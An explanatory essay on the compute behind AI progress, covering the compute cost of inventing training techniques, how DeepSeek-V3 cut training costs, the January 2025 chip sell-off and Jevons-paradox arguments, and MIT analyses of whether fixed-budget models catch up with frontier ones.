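A technique that helps most on large training runs may still take little compute to invent. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 techniques used in two leading models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate how much compute the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the techniques could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s, a kind of Nvidia chip that leading developers buy by the tens of thousands. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow the invention of new methods dramatically.

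The transformer itself falls far below both limits. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, together about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s. The Chinchilla experiments took more than 2,600 times as much compute. This difference makes sense if Chinchilla's correction is worth nothing at 10^19 FLOP, because the error it fixes is hard to notice without training large models.

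Only seven of the 36 techniques came from universities, although many more could have been developed on a modest computer. Hardware alone therefore does not explain why companies invent most of the methods they use. The count may exaggerate the companies' lead, because developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

The estimate of one half is also uncertain. Barnett counted only the experiments that the inventors published, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that a technique still helped at scale. His table has no hardware speed for 13 of the 36 techniques. Ten of those 13 used at least 10^22 FLOP, so the share possible on eight H100s is probably lower than he reports. The list also omits the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything developers do to a model after its main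 training. However, researchers with less compute would probably have designed experiments that needed less of it, which could make the estimate too low.

Barnett also counts every technique equally, although the transformer may be worth hundreds of times as much as a better learning-rate schedule. He suggests comparing each invention's cost with its gain, but has not yet done so. If techniques were weighted by value, those possible on a small computer could make up much more than half of the total, because they include the transformer.

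Josephson nevertheless thinks that large laboratories have an advantage in finding the techniques that matter most. Davidson objected that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, but Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show the value of a technique that would look useless on eight. Forethought adds that such techniques become easier to notice as runs grow. At the scale of 2026 training runs, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

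The compute needed to invent new techniques is also rising. Among techniques that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the typical new technique of 2028 to need 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. A quarter of the techniques on his list needed very few operations but often many chips, because they are ways of dividing one training run among many machines. The inventors of one such method had hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. A university with eight chips would have struggled to test that method and would have had little use for it.

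## DeepSeek in 2025: a cheap training run and the demand for chips

On Monday, January 27, 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had trained a language model comparable to leading American ones at a reported cost of $5.6 million. Many feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected. Others, including the head of Microsoft, replied that cheaper AI would lead companies to buy more.

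### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model is a transformer with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of the weights belong to small networks called experts. In nearly every layer, one shared expert processes every token. The layer also scores 256 other experts on how well they suit the token, runs the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, counting those from higher-scoring experts more heavily.

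This design wastes hardware if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the chips holding the others sit idle. Earlier models were trained with a penalty for uneven loads, which could make them worse. DeepSeek instead lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones when choosing the eight for each token, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The adjustment doesn't affect how much weight an expert's output gets.

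Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training the model takes about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its weights for every token, takes 2,448 billion.

A second technique saves memory when the model is running. A transformer writing text stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. V3 stores one much shorter list from which it can rebuild both. That takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 can handle, that comes to about 9 gigabytes instead of 66, so the same chips can serve more users. But rebuilding the lists takes extra arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What Went into Training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that attention needs as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once a text reaches about 5,000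 tokens. For a smaller Llama 3 model, this happens at about 50,000.

DeepSeek also used less precise numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, but V3 used 8 bits for most multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits cover only a small range of values. If a table contains one very large number, scaling the whole table to fit it rounds the small ones to almost nothing. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

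The remaining problem was moving data between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. The model's experts are on different chips, so every token has to be sent between them. Epoch AI calculates that sending the tokens to their experts could alone have taken more than 11 days on the slower of the cluster's two networks, and that sending the results back and updating the weights would multiply that several times. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and kept the chips calculating while data moved, but they still averaged only about 23% of their top speed. Epoch AI is more puzzled by why the run wasn't even cheaper than by its low cost.

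### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

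Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding costs, but outsiders can check the figure. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the main run needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A cluster of 2,048 H800 chips running at 23% of its top speed would finish the training run in about 55 days, which matches the reported GPU hours. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost.

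R1, which caused much of the excitement in January, added little to the training cost. It is V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI first guessed that the further training cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The $5.6 million covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries, administration and the cost of serving users. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of final training probably don't include the computing time used to make that model.

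If the final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at the three developers Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind V3, including experiments, cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

Buying the hardware would cost even more. According to BGR, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1 billion on chips. He based this on unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and concluded that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and he was calling for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But at $20,000 per chip, the price implied by his estimate, the 2,048 chips used for V3 alone would cost about $41 million.

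### The comparison with Llama

The usual benchmark for V3's efficiency is the largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Josephson gives the chip-hours.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
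| Chip-hours | 2.8 million (H800) | 30.8 million (H100) |
| Score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| Score on IFEval, a test of following instructions | 86.1% | 88.6% |

V3 therefore reached about the same quality with between a tenth and a twelfth of the resources. Each company ran its own tests, so the small differences in scores mean little.

Part of the gap reflects Meta's choice of a standard design over a mixture of experts, which it made to keep training stable. Another part reflects five months of progress in methods, which would account for a factor of about 1.6 if methods improve about threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates.

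Llama also wasn't the most efficient model of its day. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's methods were still about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in efficiency. If so, investors learned more from V3 than the leading laboratories did.

Those laboratories could also use any new techniques in V3. Josephson says V3's most important techniques are among those that work best at scale, so developers with more chips might gain even more from them. Data Center Dynamics quotes Amodei's prediction that American and Chinese companies would soon apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions of dollars. He argued that they would spend just as much and get better models than they had planned.

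### What investors feared

Nvidia's shares fell 17% that Monday, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Broadcom, another chip maker, also fell 17%, and Oracle, which runs data centres, fell 14%. DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier without causing a similar fall. The sell-off came a week after the release of R1, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

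Investors reasoned that if a good model needs a tenth of the chips, developers might soon stop increasing their orders. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor disagreed, telling clients that progress would leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less" and recommending Nvidia shares. Fortune (2025) reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became cheaper. Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in data centres, so he too had a stake in whether demand for computing power would grow.

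Share prices can fall even when investors don't expect fewer chip sales. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* points out that technology companies' valuations depended on monopoly-like profits, which a cheap rival threatens even if total use of AI grows. Customers with thinner profits may also bargain harder over chip prices.

### The arithmetic of the rebound

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote about Britain's coal supply. Steam engines were becoming more efficient, and many people expected this to save coal. Jevons replied that "the very contrary is the truth". More efficient engines made power cheaper, so factories found more uses for it and burned more coal in total.

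Economists call the extra use that follows a saving the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant and the price falls to a third, use rises by a factor of 3^e. Spending is price times use, so it changes by

(1/3) × 3^e = 3^(e−1)

| Elasticity | Use of AI | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
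| 0.5 | 1.73 times | 0.58 times |
| 1 | 3 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.20 times | 1.73 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 3 times |

Suppose the price fell because better methods need only a third of the compute for the same work. Compute use then changes by the same factor as spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute use falls by 42%. It would have fallen by 67% if nobody had used AI more, so the rebound cancels over a third of the saving. Total compute rises only when e is above 1, which is the Jevons paradox. If the price fell because chips became cheaper instead, the number of operations rises by a factor of 3^e, so it can grow even while spending shrinks.

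Nadella's slogan therefore assumes an elasticity above 1. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) interprets him as making the more cautious point that nobody should be certain efficiency will reduce demand for chips. It notes that, in theory, total use could rise or fall.

The formula fits training less well than inference, because developers choose how good a model to build, not how many models of a fixed kind to buy. Josephson quotes Amodei's view that companies put all their efficiency gains into smarter models and are limited only by their financial resources. A company that always spends everything it can raise has an elasticity of 1, since its budget stays the same whatever a given model costs. Efficiency then increases spending only if investors or customers provide more money because the model is better.

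### Barnett's case for more spending

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett made the fullest argument that efficiency would increase spending on hardware. He expected better algorithms to raise spending on AI compute in real terms and as a share of the economy. (A different Barnett listed the 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.)

He nevertheless thinks the Jevons paradox is a poor argument for this. Most studies of modern energy use find that the rebound is too weak to cancel the saving, so efficiency does reduce consumption. The effect also differs between markets, so coal use in 1865 is weak evidence about AI. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it in total, while more efficient cars have mainly saved drivers money.

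Barnett asks instead whether AI can replace other things people pay for. If it can do so easily, people spend less on those things when AI gets cheaper, and AI's share of total spending grows. If AI mainly works alongside other goods, a lower price leads people to use somewhat more of it and spend the savings elsewhere.

As computing has become cheaper, the share of the economy spent on computers has both risen and fallen. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000, but that share has since fallen to about 0.6%. Barnett suggests that the market became saturated, as it did for mobile phones, because a second phone is of little use to somebody who already has one.

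In deep learning, he finds only the first pattern so far. Spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly. He gives two reasons: better methods make large training runs more worthwhile (the performance effect), and cheaper AI can take over work that people do now. DeepSeek's techniques should improve even the largest models, so he expected them to encourage bigger runs.

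Barnett argues that in the long run, if AI could do all human work, businesses would have reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages make up about 60% of US output, a hundred times the share that goes to computing hardware.

His historical evidence disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused spending to rise, because excitement about deep learning could have caused both. The hundredfold figure is also closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If a machine did a worker's job for a tenth of the wage, and competition made sellers pass the saving on to customers, spending would match the old wage bill only if customers bought ten times as much of the work.

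### The case for needing less hardware

The sceptics' best argument is that use may not grow as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold every year, use has to triple every year to keep the same number of chips busy, reaching 243 times its original level after five years. Few products have grown that fast for long. The Kent Clark Center calls it "at best, questionable" that demand for AI would respond strongly enough.

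Barnett describes how demand might run out. At some point nearly everyone will have a good language model for routine tasks, and people can read only so many answers. If the model could then run on half the compute, the main result would be fewer chips in use. The same would happen in training if larger models stopped being noticeably better. He accepts that efficiency would reduce spending if AI stayed roughly at the level of the chatbots of early 2025.

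R1 itself was evidence against early saturation, because it used far more tokens per question even though DeepSeek had made each token cheap. Epoch AI estimates that R1's attempts at a problem averaged about 4,000 tokens during training, so a user who asks the same number of questions as before needs many times more compute.

### Spending and chips through 2026

The cut in orders that investors feared did not happen. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). By late October 2026, those four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed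 more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is much larger than the spending on chips alone.

The building boom has strained even very profitable companies. The same article reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than the cash their businesses bring in. They can sustain this only by drawing on savings or raising money from outside. If lenders lose confidence, chip orders could fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

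Computing capacity has also kept growing, though more slowly than before DeepSeek's release. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

DeepSeek used its own efficiency gains to train a larger model. The largest V4 model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six operations per weight and token, its training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. It also handles texts of a million tokens, about eight times V3's limit. At that length, it needs 27% of the compute per token that the previous version would need, and DeepSeek presents this saving as a way to take on longer tasks. DeepSeek estimates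 that V4 trails the best models by three to six months in reasoning.

The company has also been trying to get more chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese hardware was a major priority. He expected the first training chips from Huawei, China's leading supplier, as early as the last quarter of 2026. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) reports that Chinese chips already run finished models well, but their makers have struggled with training, which is harder. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its V5 model in 2027. In *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, Li (2026) calls this a crucial test.

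In December 2026 DeepSeek open-sourced its software for running models on Huawei's chips. This time, shares linked to those chips rose sharply, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two events differ, since the new software makes one supplier's chips more useful and may take sales from Nvidia. But investors had evidently stopped treating every saving by DeepSeek as bad news for chip makers.

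### Efficiency among other causes

Total spending on hardware has increased, contrary to the prediction that cheaper training would soon reduce it. It is much harder to establish whether efficiency caused the increase, because the large technology companies were already planning to spend more before January 2025. They were also competing with one another, and they expected AI to earn far more than it did at the time.

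The rebound formula can show how little the totals reveal. Planned investment by the four companies rose about 1.8-fold between 2025 and 2026. Suppose the compute needed for a given result fell to a third in that year, and everything else that affects demand would by itself have multiplied spending by g. Then

1.8 = g × 3^(e−1)

If nothing else changed, g is 1 and the elasticity is about 1.5, so efficiency caused the whole increase. If the other causes alone would have tripled spending, the elasticity is about 0.5, and efficiency held spending down. The same total is consistent with both sides of the January 2025 argument, and nobody has measured g.

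Limited hardware may also be part of the reason developers become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes efficiency as the main hope of developers that have far less compute than their competitors. DeepSeek had strong reasons to save compute because export controls limited the chips it could buy. Its spending is therefore a poor guide to how efficiency affects demand for chips, since it may have wanted many more than it could get.

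Efficiency has still probably increased spending on training somewhat, because of the performance effect. Developers were willing to pay for better models throughout this period, and each improvement in methods raised the quality that an extra billion dollars could buy. For inference, the effect on spending could be measured more directly by tracking the same customers before and after a supplier unexpectedly cuts its prices. If their bills rose while the model stayed the same, demand would be elastic enough for the Jevons paradox.

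## A thousand-dollar budget against a growing one: whether small models catch up

DeepSeek came close to the best American models with a training run that cost about $5.6 million. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that even "meek" models, from a developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training, will eventually be almost as good as those of a rival that multiplies its spending every year.

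### The gap in loss, year by year

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the paper's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Each year, better chips multiply the operations a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The developer whose budget stays at $1,000 therefore gets 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. Its rival benefits from the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

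The paper converts compute C into loss with a scaling law based on the Chinchilla experiments:

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

At 10^20 FLOP the first term is 0.85, so both developers start with a loss of 2.55. After t years the gap between them is

0.85 · (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Year | Rival's budget | Loss with fixed budget | Rival's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
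| 3.3 | $67,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 (peak) |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

At first the rival's model improves faster, and the gap in loss widens. Later the rival's loss gets so close to the floor of 1.7 that more spending can barely reduce it, while the shared improvements keep lowering the loss of the model trained on the fixed budget. The gap then closes even though the ratio between the budgets grows without limit, whereas the ratio stayed constant in the earlier example with three budgets.

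The $113 trillion budget in the last row is impossible, since it is several times the yearly output of the United States, but the result doesn't depend on it. In year 20 the fixed-budget model is 0.012 above the floor, so it could not trail by more than that even if the rival had infinite compute. If the rival stopped raising its budget after year 5, the gap in year 10 would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

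The gap peaks when the two losses are falling equally fast. Writing α for the exponent, that happens after

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57) ≈ 0.52/α years

With α = 0.155, the rival's advantage peaks after 3.3 years. The paper starts the race in 2017, when $1,000 was roughly a leading budget, so the peak would have come around 2020. A smaller exponent delays the peak. The exponent in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, 0.057, puts it after about nine years, which the paper rounds to ten. The exponent that Gundlach's team later measured for transformers, 0.093, puts it after 5.6 years.

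With a smaller exponent α, the gap peaks later but at the same height, about 24% of the above-floor loss that both developers started with. If α is 0.057, everything takes 2.7 times as long, so the relative decline that takes ten years in the table would take 27.

### Are the growth rates realistic?

The paper's figure for the growth in the rival's spending, 3.57-fold a year, looks about right for recent years. The paper gets it by dividing a fivefold yearly growth in training compute by the 1.4-fold improvement in chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, although only 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

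The assumed rate of shared improvement, 3.92-fold a year, is more doubtful. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the nanochat program, calculates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). At 3.92-fold a year, the cost would have fallen from $43,000 to about $3 instead of $73. If shared improvements amount to 2.5-fold a year, the gap peaks at 0.26 after 4.4 years and is still 0.18 in year 10, twice the figure in the table. The MIT experiments with transformers also suggest that better algorithms help small training runs less than the historical average implies, and a developer with $1,000 can afford only small runs.

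People do train models on such budgets. By March 2026, changes to the program and a better dataset had cut the price of a GPT-2-grade model to about $48, according to the documentation of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025). He describes the result as "a bit like talking to a kindergartener". A thousand dollars would buy about 20 times as much training, but the resulting model would still be clearly weaker than the leading ones. Yet on the paper's figures, a $1,000 model of 2026 should trail the frontier by only about 0.1 in loss. Either the real gap is larger or a gap of 0.1 makes an enormous practical difference, and probably both.

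### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most people want to use a model, not train one, so the paper also considers a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. Epoch AI's slowest estimate is that the price of a given quality of output falls ninefold a year. The paper uses this estimate and assumes that the user can run a model nine times as large each year for the same money.

Properly training a model nine times as large takes 81 times the compute, because it also needs about nine times as much training text. With better training methods included, the effective compute behind the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the frontier. The user soon catches up with the best existing model and stays level with it.

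This is much faster than catching up in training, but it depends on someone else paying to train the large model and then selling access to it. The calculation counts some of the improvement twice, which the paper acknowledges but argues is a small error. It also attributes the whole fall in prices to running ever larger models more cheaply, when some of it may come from suppliers accepting lower profits.

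Gundlach and his co-authors assume that extra compute used to answer a question can substitute for training compute, and so has the same diminishing returns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested leading models on seven benchmarks and found that the returns vary by task. More compute raised scores well above their published levels in advanced mathematics, very hard exam questions and computer security, but added much less in health advice and software engineering. On the first group of tasks, a user with a fixed budget can get worse answers than a richer user, even with access to the best model.

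### What the leaderboards of 2025 showed

The paper tests its argument on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with mixed results. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly approached the best overall score, as the inference version of the argument predicts.

No comparable record exists for training budgets, so the paper uses models with seven billion weights as a stand-in for a fixed budget. The gap between these models and the best ones stayed the same or grew. That fits the theory, under which the gap for models of this size should peak around 2027, but the largest gap in the data appeared earlier, in 2023 and 2024. Developers also spend far more on training a small model than they used to, so using model size in place of budget should have made catching up look easier than it is. A summary of the work, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), calls the data suggestive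 but sparse.

### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

A year after the first paper, a team including some of the same researchers showed that the paper's conclusion depends on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) starts with any score that never falls when compute rises and has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly.

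As compute grows without limit, such a score approaches a single value, the lowest number it never exceeds. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach that same value, one sooner than the other, and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. This holds for any two growth rates and doesn't depend on a scaling law, but the proof doesn't show how long the gap takes to shrink.

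If a score has no upper limit, whether the gap between the two developers keeps growing depends on how fast the score rises with compute. Suppose the score is the logarithm of compute, log C. The gap then grows without limit, because each year adds ln 14 to one developer's score and only ln 3.92 to the other's. The ratio of the two scores settles at ln 14 / ln 3.92, or about 1.93. If the score is instead log log C, the gap is the logarithm of that ratio, so it settles at ln 1.93, about 0.66.

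The gap in an unbounded score P(C) therefore closes if and only if P(C)/log log C tends to zero as compute C grows. The theorem's one regularity condition is that the rate at which P rises per unit of log log C must eventually move in only one direction, which rules out scores that keep alternating between fast and slow growth.

As compute C grows from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP, log log C rises only from 3.8 to 4.5, so almost any unbounded measure people use will rise faster. In practice, the gap therefore closes if the measure has a ceiling and usually persists otherwise.

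The trouble is that many capabilities can be measured in both ways.

| Capability | Measure with a ceiling | Related measure without one |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Share of correct answers | Number of nines in that share (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Playing a game without draws | Win rate against a fixed opponent | Playing strength |
| Writing software | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Longest task completed at a fixed success rate |
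| Behaving safely | Share of tasks without harmful behaviour | Expected harm, if each incident can do more damage as models improve |

Chess engines keep getting stronger with more compute, so a large computer can still beat a small one. But an engine running on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, and anyone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from more compute.

#### Two software engineers

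Fogelson and colleagues compare two engineers who both use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so as models improve, she will notice less and less difference between a cheap model and the best one. The second wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish with an acceptable risk of failure, and for him the best model keeps its advantage.

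Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, and a single error ruins the task. The longest task it can finish with probability q then has about

n = −ln(q)/ε

steps. If the second engineer accepts a 50% chance of success, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises n from about 69 to 693.

When errors are rare, the share of wrong answers is roughly proportional to the loss above the floor, so halving the errors means halving that part of the loss. With an exponent of 0.155, this takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times as much compute. In the worked example, the rival halves its errors every 1.7 years and the fixed-budget developer every 3.3 years. By year 20 the gap in loss is only 0.01, but the fixed-budget model makes about 50 mistakes for every one its rival makes. A company that leaves the model to process a million invoices unchecked will certainly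 notice the difference, though someone who reads every answer may not.

The paper illustrates this with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a person. In the trend it uses, this length doubles every seven months at the frontier. A developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. With these inputs, the gap in success on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points in 2028 and almost disappears by 2040. By then the leading model could complete tasks that would take a person about 5,000 years, while the fixed-budget developer's model could complete tasks of about eight months. Fogelson and colleagues present these figures as stylised estimates, and they should not be read as a forecast. But they show that two developers' scores on a measure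 can stay far apart for years even when they are certain to converge.

#### Dangerous capabilities

Some harms require only a certain level of capability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon, most of the danger is already present, whether or not better models exist. If such a capability has a threshold, developers with fixed budgets will eventually cross it as costs fall. In that case, limiting a country's chip supply delays the danger but doesn't prevent it.

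The first paper calls the time before that happens the governance window, and Heim and Pilz call it the critical period. Lynch told MIT Sloan that "you can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." That may be true of capabilities with a threshold. It is less likely to be true of the number of targets an attacker can hit at once, or of a contest between attackers and defenders who both keep improving, since neither has an obvious ceiling.

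### Does loss track usefulness?

Few people buy a model to predict text, so the first paper relates loss to more practical measures in two ways. First, it fits an S-shaped curve that links loss to scores on MMLU, an older benchmark. The gap between the two developers' scores is small at first, then large, then small again. Second, it considers tasks that require several correct answers in a row, where the larger developer keeps its advantage for longer.

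The paper also calculates how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5% risk of error, the number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That is about 13 tokens at the peak of the race, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. The paper emphasises this rise, but 220 tokens is still less than a page. Real readers would need much more text because they can't see the probabilities each model assigns to each word.

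Research on actual tasks gives less reason for confidence. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study in which loss corresponded to capability across different model designs and sizes, as long as the models were trained on the same data.

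The two developers in the worked example, unlike real competitors, learn from the same data, so comparing their losses is fair. A company that pays doctors and programmers to write training examples can gain a lead in medicine or programming that hardly affects its average loss on web text. Even with identical data, a small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in skill. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict text that involves it, but such text is so rare that learning them barely lowers the average loss.

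### Reinforcement learning and self-generated data

The convergence argument is about models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. As they improve, they have fewer abilities left to learn. But developers now follow this stage, called pretraining, with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. They also train models on text generated by other models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their argument still holds with these changes, since developers can now choose what their models learn.

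Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested part of this question with chess. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best solution. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final performance with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. They found the same pattern in a one-billion-weight model trained mainly on mathematical text.

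Loss therefore remains informative after reinforcement learning, at least in small models whose developers all use the same data and methods. But the experiments show an advantage for large budgets that is missing from the convergence argument. Models pretrained on more data started from a higher level and improved faster with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for one of the smaller models. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced before.

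Reinforcement learning does have diminishing returns of its own. In more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (K/C)^B)

Here R0 is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, K is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

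The ceiling depended on the method and the size of the model, which weakens the advantage it seems to give the smaller developer. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models had higher ceilings. Some methods that looked better on small budgets turned out worse on large ones. The proof of convergence assumes that both developers are on the same curve. A developer with a worse method or a smaller model is on a lower curve and will stay behind until it can change one or the other. Shared progress may eventually allow that if the better methods don't stay secret.

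The effect of self-generated data is harder to assess. A richer developer can have its models produce and check more solutions, then train the next model on the results. Neither MIT paper models this process, and in the reinforcement learning experiments the researchers controlled the pretraining data. Self-generated data is the most plausible way for the leaders to avoid convergence, although nobody has shown that it removes diminishing returns.

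### Decades of theory and months of competition

In the worked example, the fixed-budget developer falls further behind its rival in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. Measured from the start, it takes 1.93 times as long as its rival to reach any given loss. In year 10 it matches the model its rival had 4.8 years earlier, and in year 20 the delay is almost ten years.

Customers will mind the delay only if the older level of performance isn't good enough for them. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models to passenger aircraft, which got faster for decades and then stopped getting faster because few travellers would pay for supersonic flight. He suspects that many tasks need much smaller models than today's best, and doubts that someone asking for a taco recipe benefits from a model that can settle open problems in mathematics. For such users,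 a delay of five years soon stops mattering. The same delay would be fatal to a company that sells programming agents to customers who switch whenever a better one appears, because even a tiny lead is enough in a winner-takes-all market.

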